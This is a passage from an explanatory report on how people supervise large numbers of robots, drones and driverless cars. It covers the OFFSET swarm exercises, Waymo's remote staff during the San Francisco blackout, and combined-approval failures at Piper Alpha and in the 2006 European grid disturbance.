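On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander launched the whole plan within seconds, and many robots blocked one another. Normally the commander would have waited for the robots to clear the blockages themselves, but with visitors watching, began issuing extra tactics early. During the visit, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. Some of the difference may be due to stress, which the commander rated at the maximum shortly before the shift.

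The longest period of overload came the next day, when the communication network kept failing while the commander was trying to issue tactics to 30 simulated robots. Network problems could also delay position reports by half a minute or more. One commander said "We were flying blind" about a shift in which they kept assigning robots anyway. Both commanders also found it disruptive to stop and talk to colleagues.

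Launching a mission plan took little work, but one commander said that anxiety was "really high" at that moment because pressing one wrong button could have very bad consequences. A workload score would not show that this decision needed special care.

### Did one person supervise 100 robots?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" and report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. But they do not report how many objectives each shift achieved, and their accounts of individual shifts are mixed. Hostile tags disabled many robots before they got far into the town. On 17 November, network failures disrupted the first hour and a half. In the final shift, a commander sent five drones to a target that needed several robots at once, and only one took off.

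On 16 November, 74 different real robots went out during the visit, but they were not all working at once because their batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The next day, one commander had more than 100 simulated robots on assignments at the same time, and the workload estimates mostly stayed normal. However, simulated robots could not block one another in these exercises.

The commander also had a lot of human help. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for danger and revived disabled drones. One was responsible for telling the commander which plan and tactics to issue, so the commander did not always make the decision. Another OFFSET team divided the work more formally into five roles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). These included a commander who followed the mission without directly commanding the swarm, an operator who turned the plan into tactics,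 and an engineer who monitored the robots' health.

Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and had helped develop the system. They knew its faults, such as that the route planner might discard points placed too close together. An ordinary operator would probably have found the same shifts harder. There was also no comparison group. Running the same missions with 20 robots, or with newly trained commanders, would have given some idea of how much the swarm's size and the commanders' experience mattered.

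For someone who approves combined plans, the most serious omission is that nobody measured how often the commander caught a bad one. A test could have planted a plan that sends two groups of drones through the same gap at the same height. Workload is a poor substitute, because a commander who launched every plan without looking would have a very low workload. OFFSET is good evidence that trained people can keep a large swarm busy with ready-made tactics, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would notice a bad combination.

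The final shift showed how a second approver can create new interactions. The commanders split their part of the town into east and west, but neither could see a tactic the other was preparing until it was issued. One felt that sharing the job reduced the workload, while the other felt that it added work, partly because of having to warn of possible conflicts and work out whose orders had caused what happened near the boundary. In the last few minutes, both were sending robots to the east side and had to coordinate by talking.

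### Changing the size of a swarm

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues later studied what happens when robots join or leave a swarm (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026). They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers reported its colour and rated their workload.

People tended to report more workload when the number of drones had dropped slightly since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. After a small increase, they tended to report the same or less. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after reductions. The effects were modest, and the task, remembering a colour, is much simpler than judging a plan. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring, leaving people to assign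 tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. They also consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. The OFFSET shifts are consistent with that view.

### How many delivery drones one person may oversee

Adams expects delivery companies to want one person responsible for very large numbers of drones. By default, the US Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 107.35*) bars anyone from acting as remote pilot of more than one small drone at a time. According to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance reproduced by Rupprecht Law, automation does not change this limit.

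Companies can apply for exceptions. In 2026 the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* for Manna Drone Delivery allowed a pilot to operate more than one drone at once and beyond the pilot's sight. Delivery companies also need an air carrier certificate, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

A proposed set of rules called Part 108 would replace the fixed limit for many flights beyond the operator's sight. A company could not give a "flight coordinator" more drones than that person could manage safely, in emergencies as well as normal conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). The proposal sets no number, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Coordinators would intervene if necessary but would not need a pilot's certificate. They would give high-level commands instead of flying the drones,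 much as the OFFSET commanders did. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), critics objected that this removes the safety backstop of a person who can take direct control.

The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The rule had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

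The requirement to plan for emergencies matters because many drones can need help at once. On 17 November 2021, with gusts of 28 miles per hour at Fort Campbell, drones of one model began falling almost immediately after launch. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, and the commander could not start ordering the remaining drones of that model home until about six minutes after launch. The average workload for that shift was 50, well within the normal range. A company that used such an average to decide how many drones to give each coordinator would have too few people for an emergency like this one.

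## Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's driverless taxis to request help at about the same time. Waymo, an Alphabet company, relies on remote staff to respond to these requests, but the cars otherwise drive themselves. One person can serve dozens of cars as long as few need help at once. That evening the staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the streets while they waited for a response.

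### How a car asks for confirmation

A Waymo car sends a request to remote staff when its software encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The request goes to an available staff member certified for that type of question, who answers it and returns to a common pool. Staff don't watch a particular car between requests, according to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator.

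The staff advise the car's software but do not steer the car. The software can delay or reject a suggestion, for example when it detects a cyclist about to enter the proposed path. While a request is pending, the software stays in control and keeps working on the question. Waymo wrote in its letter that staff answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers.

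Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, Waymo (2026) said that cars wait until staff have dealt with such a request. The staff member was therefore an approver. The car's software could reject a yes, but the car would not normally cross without one.

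Waymo's cars can reject a remote assistant's bad advice, but this has not always prevented mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. These figures date from February, so staffing may have been different on the night of the blackout.

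### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo, some traffic signals were dark from noon, and for several hours its cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose well above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still off.

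In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published soon afterwards, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It blamed the delays on a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, focuses on what happened to emergency crews. Problems started before the 5 pm surge. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.

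At 5:14 pm a dispatcher sent out an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 another dispatcher called about a Waymo that was fully blocking a street near a fire, and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. The blackout had overloaded both the hotline and the queue of cars waiting for remote staff, because the waiting cars gave emergency crews a reason to call. A smaller warning had come in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response.

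### Counting cars and counting stops

Waymo's filing shows that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that together they made 1,593 stops. Each stop lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a stop in which the car can't proceed without outside help. At least 764 of the stops were repeats by cars that had already stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a hearing on 2 March that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars.

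| | Waymo's account | City agencies' accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 829 cars in the area, 1,593 stops | Over 1,500 cars stalled (SFCTA) |
| Retrieved by hand | Less than 4% of stops, so at most 63 | At least 63 (SFCTA) |
| Moved by emergency crews | Two cases known to Waymo | At least four incidents (SFMTA) |
| Effect on emergency crews | Waymo declined to speculate | One ambulance delayed 40 minutes, crews blocked at two fires |

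Waymo cautions that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car stuck in ordinary congestion can also meet the definition. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA cautions that its records miss many incidents, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork, and that it is hard to separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

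Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Cars returning to a depot presumably still had to cross the dark intersections, so suspending rides could not clear the streets immediately.

At a meeting with regulators on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the count three weeks later.

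### A backlog that grows by 160 requests a minute

Waymo hasn't published how often its cars ask for help, so the following rates are invented. If 70 people each answer one request every 30 seconds, together they clear 140 a minute. If 1,500 requests arrive over five minutes, or 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 160 a minute and reaches 800. The last car to ask then waits almost six minutes (800 / 140 ≈ 5.7).

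| Requests | Arrivals per minute | Backlog after five minutes | Wait for the last car in the surge | Time to clear the backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 spread over an hour | 25 | 0 | None | None |
| 1,500 within five minutes | 300 | 800 | 5.7 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| The same surge, plus 100 a minute from other cars | 400 | 1,300 | 9.3 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

In the last row, the staff were already fairly busy. After the surge they can spare only 40 answers a minute for the backlog, so clearing it takes more than half an hour.

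The result is sensitive to the assumption that each answer takes 30 seconds. If each takes 14 seconds, 70 people can clear 300 requests a minute, and no backlog forms in the second case. Real staff may also have been slower than assumed, or some may not have been certified to answer this kind of question.

A blackout also produces repeat requests, because a car that gets its answer soon meets another dark signal. If all 829 cars are out at once and each needs a new confirmation after two minutes of driving, one person can keep only five cars moving (the fan-out), and 70 people can keep 350 moving. The other 479 cars are waiting in the queue at any moment, and each car waits about 3.4 minutes for every two minutes it drives.

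No one could have predicted this from the average load on the day. Spread evenly over the eleven hours from noon, 7,000 dark signals come to fewer than 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation, five or six people could have kept up at the assumed 30 seconds each. So the requests must have been heavily bunched, or each took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer them. The published figures don't show which.

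Managers often plan staffing by taking the average load and adding a margin for chance. That works when requests are independent. Suppose 100 requests a minute arrive at random and each takes 30 seconds on average. Answering them all without delay takes 50 people on average. If requests instead arrive in groups of n, the average stays the same but the number needed varies much more. For an average of L people, and answering times that follow the usual exponential distribution, queueing theory gives:

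standard deviation = √(L × (n + 1) / 2)

With independent requests, n is 1 and the standard deviation is about 7, so a staff of 70 is nearly three standard deviations above the average load and will seldom fall behind. With groups of 100, arriving once a minute on average, the standard deviation is about 50. Staying the same number of standard deviations above the average would take roughly 190 people, although the average load hasn't changed.

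*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies staffing for remote vehicle support in a design where each car that needs help sends a batch of possible future scenarios to many people at once. In a blackout, the batch comes instead from many cars with the same problem, so their requests are correlated.

### Cautious cars and blocked streets

A driverless car that waits at a dark intersection until someone confirms it can cross is reasonably careful. If one car does this on a quiet street, other drivers go around it. But several cars waiting at neighbouring intersections can block a main road, and driverless cars stuck behind them may also stop and request help. A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless car.

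The combined result was therefore much worse than any single car's caution would suggest. The approver had to judge whether one car could safely cross one intersection, and could do that correctly without considering an ambulance two streets away or which car was holding up the most traffic. If three cars are stopped in a line, answering the third one first doesn't get any of them moving, because the first two still block it.

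An approver answering one car at a time also could not decide whether the fleet should still be on the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

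A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the company waited to suspend service because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is a good reason not to cancel trips already under way, but a weaker one for accepting new passengers for almost an hour after requests began to surge. An earlier suspension might still have come too late for the ambulance, which set out only about 15 minutes after the surge began.

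### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to every car there. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

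Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. In the invented surge of 1,500 requests, the backlog would peak at 320 instead of 800 if the alert and the message to the fleet together took two minutes and the message stopped all further requests.

Waymo doesn't report how often staff used to tell a car not to cross, so it's unclear whether the cars lose a useful check. The confirmations mostly caused delay if staff almost always approved the crossing, but some protection is gone if they sometimes prevented a collision. The safe crossings on 20 December don't show which is true, because Waymo doesn't say how many of them a person had confirmed.

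A wrong setting sent to every car in a region could also cause many more bad crossings than a wrong answer to one car. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car set to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop must still recognise an officer waving it back. Regional settings deserve much more scrutiny than a single confirmation, and there are few enough of them that people could provide it.

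According to SFCTA, Waymo has also created a form of triage for its operational problems. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes something similar for remote support, with software that identifies which vehicles are likely to need a person's attention and briefly explains their situation. Triage could have moved the car in front of the ambulance to the head of the queue, though it wouldn't have shortened the queue.

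Other companies describe different precautions in their letters to Markey. Zoox, a robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service or bring in more people. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar fallback for cars that lose their connection, but on 20 December many cars seem to have been connected and received no answer from remote staff.

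City supervisors want Waymo to have more remote staff and to be able to add many more in an emergency. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where cars stall and for how long. Missy Cummings, who worked on the MIT vehicle-scheduling experiments, saw the outage as evidence that regulators need rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and co-authors argued that officials should check, before an emergency arises, whether robotaxi companies can meet their obligations, Smart Cities Dive reports.

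Companies would probably learn the most for their money from exercises. A company could simulate a thousand requests arriving within five minutes and measure how long the last car waits, without blocking any streets.

### What the Senate inquiry could not find out

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. All seven replied, and none disclosed how often its staff help the cars. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most of them alone, and that publishing the number would help competitors.

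The number is essential for judging whether 70 people are enough, though Waymo may be right that it is a poor measure of driving skill. At 30 seconds a request, 70 people could answer at most about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so the staffing figure shows only that staff answer at most about one request every three miles. The true rate could be a hundredth of that. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity.

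Much of the inquiry's report concerns the delay in sending a signal between a car and its remote staff, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's delay was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A tenth of a second may matter when the scene around a car is changing, but signal delay did not cause cars to stand still for more than two minutes. To investigate those stops, the inquiry would have needed data on the companies' longest waits during a surge.

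Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### New rules and more stranded cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can issue electronic orders to clear an area of driverless cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The rules also cover training for remote assistants and reporting of immobilised vehicles (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

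The 30-second limit applies to the hotline, where one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes, but not to requests from the cars themselves. An order to clear an area is closer to what was needed during the blackout, because it is a single decision about many cars.

The staff of the Public Utilities Commission, the state's other regulator, approved Waymo's expansion on 14 August after asking the company for more information about its procedures during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review and that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

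The fleet kept growing. A recall in May covered 3,791 Waymo robotaxis, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* (2026). If 70 people were still on duty, each would have had 54 cars instead of 43.

On 4 July, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymos in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, ABC7 San Francisco reports in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, for reasons unrelated to the blackout, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in one case three cars entered the same closed section of road. That case may be an example of the shared flaws that Reid and colleagues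 warn about.

A week after the ban took effect, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out helps with dark signals, but not with floods or fireworks traffic. Waymo can prepare a message for each kind of event it has already seen, but when an unfamiliar one occurs, it will again need someone with the authority to take cars off the road before the queue builds up.

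## Approvals that failed in combination: Piper Alpha and the European grid

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's staff were overwhelmed with requests. In two older accidents, people had only a few jobs to approve and plenty of time to think about them. Both accidents began with approved work that became dangerous because of something else happening at the same time. On 6 July 1988, operators on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump that was missing its safety valve, and 167 people died. On 4 November 2006, a German grid company switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass, and more than 15 million European households lost electricity.

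### Two permits for one pump

Companies control dangerous maintenance with a permit to work, a document that states exactly what a crew will do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. According to HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, a responsible person assesses the work and checks its safety at each stage. The crew signs the permit to show that it understands the risks. The person who issues permits is an approver whose job includes keeping different pieces of work from conflicting.

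Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a liquid, mostly propane, that the platform separated from natural gas. One pump ran while the other was on standby. On 6 July, pump A was out of service under two permits, one for a pump repair that had not started and one for work on the pump's pressure relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high. Workers had taken the valve to a workshop for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate.

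The valve passed its test that day, but the fitter had no equipment to hoist it back into place and suspended the permit until the morning, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018). The plate stayed on the pipe. Nobody had tested it for leaks, and it was probably loose.

About three and a half hours later, at 21:45, pump B stopped and the operators could not restart it. They needed pump A to keep up production. They knew that the repair had not begun, so Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, consider that restarting the pump would not have been unreasonable. But the operators did not know that the valve was missing. Condensate leaked from under the plate and exploded at about 22:00.

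Most of the physical evidence sank, and none of the platform's senior managers survived. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen sat for 180 days and concluded that this was the most likely cause. It estimated that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate had escaped.

Neither permit was unreasonable. Removing the valve was safe as long as the pump stayed off, and running the pump would have been safe enough with the valve in place. The danger came only from running the pump without the valve. The operators thought they were cancelling a precaution for a repair that nobody had started, but that precaution also protected the work on the valve.

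### Why the night shift did not know

The two permits did not refer to each other. According to CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an engineering institute's summary of the Cullen report, one was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office. Searching the safety office might not have helped, because staff there filed permits by trade rather than location. An operator looking for everything that affected pump A would have had to guess which trades were working on it.

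The valve belonged one floor up, about eight metres above the pump and 15 metres away, so an operator at the pump could not readily see that it was missing.

At the handover, the outgoing and incoming shifts discussed the pump repair but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The platform's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the work site and sign permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that time, so maintenance workers had got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it on a desk.

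HSE now advises companies to plan for a rush of permits at the start of a shift, either by spreading the work out or by providing more approvers at busy times. The same measures would help someone supervising many agents, especially if several of them finish overnight work and ask for approval in the morning.

A physical lock would have depended less on anyone's memory. To restart pump A, the operators had to restore its electricity and reconnect the air supply to its valves, which they could then open with buttons on a nearby panel. Those valves were not locked shut. If the valve crew had locked them and kept the key, the operators would have had to find the crew before restarting the pump.

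Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they had too little training and that nobody monitored it. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported his criticism that Occidental, the operating company, had not trained people well enough to make the permit system effective.

Management had taken a lack of complaints as evidence that the permits were working. The lead safety operator monitored the system and reported no problems, and nobody more senior checked independently. A permit system can go wrong for years without an accident if no two omissions affect the same equipment, but here there had been warnings. A rigger had died on the platform ten months before the disaster, in an accident that exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers, and in 1988 a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at company headquarters about the permits.

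### How a small leak destroyed the platform

Better permits might have prevented the leak, but a leak of 30 kilograms need not have killed 167 people. Piper Alpha began as an oil platform, and its owners later added gas treatment equipment beside the control room and beneath the radio room and living quarters. The designers had planned for fires and did not properly reconsider the layout when gas added a risk of explosion. The first blasts wrecked the control room and cut off communications almost at once.

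Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent their oil through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. Managers there knew that something was wrong but assumed they would be told to shut down if necessary. Oil from the two platforms flowed back through a valve that had failed to close tightly and fed a fire beneath Piper Alpha's gas pipelines. The first of these burst at about 22:20, after which Piper Alpha could not be saved. Tartan did not stop producing oil until about 22:40, and Claymore until about 23:00. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference.

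The crew had been taught to wait in the living quarters for evacuation, mainly by helicopter, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. At least 81 people died in the quarters while they waited for instructions. Some survivors had never learned where the life rafts were. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, all by finding their own way into the sea.

The platform's fire pumps could have cooled the pipelines, but they were switched to manual and nobody could reach them through the smoke. Staff had switched them to protect divers, who could be pulled toward an intake if a pump started automatically. Piper Alpha's staff kept the pumps on manual whenever divers were in the water, which was most of the time, while other platforms did so only when a diver was close to an intake. Five years earlier, an auditor had recommended ending this practice. Even with the pumps running,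 the water might not have saved the platform, because tests that May had found that about half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected area were blocked.

The practice resembled the restart of pump A in one respect. Staff had a good reason to override the automatic pumps during certain dives, but they kept doing so when the reason no longer applied.

### Showing conflicting jobs together

The Cullen inquiry made 106 recommendations, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*. It did not propose a single permit system for the whole industry, which Cullen considered neither necessary nor practicable, according to a British minister quoted in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*. HSE now advises companies to link related permits and display them systematically, so that staff can see which equipment is isolated or under repair.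 On Piper Alpha, a board arranged by equipment would have put the pump and valve permits next to each other.

Offshore companies also plan for simultaneous operations, in which one job affects the risk of another. In Norway, Working Together for Safety's *Simultaneous Operations* (2021) provides a colour-coded grid for work on oil wells. The planner assumes that the platform is producing oil or gas, finds a second activity in the grid, and reads across to see whether a third can be added. Green means the third activity is normally safe, yellow that it needs a risk assessment, and red that the planner should generally forbid it. For example, if the crew is producing while drilling a well that is not in a safe condition, it may lower tools into another well that it has secured, but it may not do the hot work listed in the grid, such as welding.

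The grid covers combinations of three activities, while the drug warnings described earlier compare two prescriptions at a time. This is possible because engineers can sort well work into about 15 types and judge the combinations in advance. The grid does not cover combinations of four or more activities, and each company still has to check that it fits its own platform.

For less routine combinations, Working Together for Safety recommends a meeting of people from every affected department. They break the jobs into steps, work out which critical steps could coincide, and decide under what conditions the jobs may run together. They should also consider what happens if the schedule changes. One person, the offshore installation manager, has overall responsibility but doesn't have to discover every interaction alone.

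Software now does some of the comparison. IntelliPERMIT, an electronic permit system, shows current and planned work on a site map and alerts the people involved to new conflicts it detects. Wolters Kluwer's *Integrated Simultaneous Operations Feature* describes a product that shows risk levels in real time and leaves the permit issuer to assess each possible conflict by how far apart the jobs are. Both descriptions come from the companies selling the software, and neither gives the share of conflicts caught or the rate of false alarms.

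A check based on distance might have flagged the valve and the pump on Piper Alpha, which were only 15 metres apart. But a pipe connected them, and two jobs on the same pipe can be much farther apart. The software would also have had to keep including the permit in its checks after it was suspended, and to check the restart of the pump.

Thirty years after Piper Alpha, the Loss Prevention Bulletin reported that most permit systems generally worked as intended but many had shortcomings. A common one was missing signatures when crews handed equipment back. Some sites still did not always lock isolation valves, and crews occasionally removed a pump without fitting a plate over the open pipe.

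### The N-1 rule

Electricity flowing between two places divides among all the lines that connect them. If one line fails, its share moves to the others immediately. Automatic protection then disconnects any line that becomes badly overloaded, which pushes more power onto the rest. A single failure can spread across a continent this way.

To prevent this, grid operators follow the N-1 rule. A grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and power stations, must be able to lose any one of them without setting off a chain of further failures or cutting off a significant number of customers. The rule applies to the grid's current state, so if one line is already out for maintenance, the grid must still be able to survive the loss of another.

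Suppose four identical lines carry 1,800 megawatts (MW) between two regions. Each can carry up to 1,000 MW, and the power divides equally among them.

| Lines in service | Load on each | Load on each if one more fails | Meets the N-1 rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 450 MW | 600 MW | Yes |
| 3 | 600 MW | 900 MW | Yes |
| 2 | 900 MW | 1,800 MW | No |

Two maintenance crews each ask to switch off one line. The approver could safely grant either request, but granting both would break the rule. The violation is hard to see from the instruments, because the two remaining lines carry 900 MW each and neither is overloaded. A load flow calculation, which works out how much power each line carries, would show nothing wrong. An N-1 analysis would show the violation, because it repeats that calculation with each remaining element removed in turn.

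The rule keeps the number of cases manageable. A grid with 1,000 elements needs 1,000 calculations. Testing every pair of failures would need 499,500, because pairs multiply quickly, as they do with approval requests. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, testing single failures would take under two minutes and testing pairs nearly 14 hours. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the grid can withstand two unrelated failures at the same moment.

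### A ship leaves three hours early

The Meyerwerft shipyard stands on the River Ems in north-west Germany. When it delivers a large ship, the grid company has to switch off a high-voltage line across the river for safety. The line, Conneforde–Diele, had two circuits and belonged to E.ON Netz, the transmission company for that part of Germany. E.ON had already switched it off for ships several times when, on 18 September 2006, the shipyard asked it to do so again at 01:00 on 5 November so that the cruise ship Norwegian Pearl could reach the North Sea.

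*System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, describes careful preparation for the original date. E.ON's analysis showed no violation of the N-1 rule, and on 27 October the company provisionally approved the request. It informed two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, which analysed their own grids and found them heavily loaded but secure. The companies also agreed to reduce the capacity for electricity trade from Germany to the Netherlands by 350 MW, and later by another 159 MW.

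Around noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the disconnection forward by three hours, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON gave provisional approval. UCTE gives two accounts of how E.ON checked the change. Its chronology mentions a new analysis that found no N-1 violation, while its chapter on causes reports that E.ON considered such an analysis unnecessary and only estimated the flows from experience.

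E.ON did not tell its neighbours, RWE and TenneT, about the new time until 19:00 on 4 November, more than a day after the change. It had sent its usual forecast for 4 November to all the other operators on the evening of 3 November, but the forecast left out the disconnection. Any operator that used it to look for problems would have tested a grid with the line still working.

| | Original plan (5 November, 01:00) | New plan (4 November, 22:00) |
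| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to neighbours | Nine days | Three hours |
| E.ON's final check | N-1 analysis before provisional approval | Load flow calculation and an estimate |
| RWE's check | N-1 analysis in advance | N-1 analysis at 21:30, without failures inside E.ON's grid |
| Trade capacity from Germany to the Netherlands | Reduced by 509 MW | No reduction |

Operators could not reschedule the cuts in trade to match the ship's new passage time. The auction rules required them to announce any reduction by about 08:00 on the previous day, and the shipyard made its request four hours after that deadline. UCTE later calculated that a change of 340 MW in the flow from Germany to the Netherlands altered the load on the most critical line by about 70 MW. At that ratio, a reduction of 509 MW would have taken about 105 MW off the line. This may not have been enough to satisfy the N-1 rule, but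 it would have left more room for the changes that followed.

Just before the switching, E.ON calculated the load flow and found no line over its limit. Its staff then assumed, without calculating, that the grid would also meet the N-1 rule. As in the example of the four lines, the load flow result did not justify that assumption. RWE performed an N-1 analysis at 21:30 but left out failures inside E.ON's grid, which no common standard required it to include. RWE and TenneT both agreed to the switching after finding their own grids secure.

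Other approved work had also weakened the grid. Several lines were out of service for maintenance and construction, as was usual at weekends. At Borken, an E.ON substation, construction had split the equipment in two, so power could not flow through it from east to west. UCTE calls this an unfavourable factor. Someone who considered only the request about the ship could have missed the split, but an N-1 analysis of the grid's actual state would have included it.

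### Thirty-one minutes

E.ON switched off the second circuit at 21:39 and immediately received warnings about high flows on two other lines. UCTE's simulations later showed that the failure of either of these lines would have overloaded a third, Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, which linked E.ON's grid to RWE's. Protection equipment would then have disconnected the third line at once. The grid was therefore already breaching the N-1 rule, although it still seemed to work.

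At 21:41 RWE told E.ON that its safety limit for the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line was 1,795 amperes (A), which the current had not yet reached. E.ON's protection equipment at one end would disconnect the line at 3,000 A, but RWE's at the other end would do so at 2,100 A. E.ON reported that its dispatchers, the staff who control the grid, did not know about the lower setting. RWE replied that it had supplied the figure in a 2003 data exchange and mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening.

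From about 22:02 the load on the line rose by about 130 MW, mainly because electricity trades and power station schedules change around the hour. UCTE considers such a rise normal at that time of night. The current passed RWE's safety limit, and at 22:08 RWE called E.ON to ask for urgent action.

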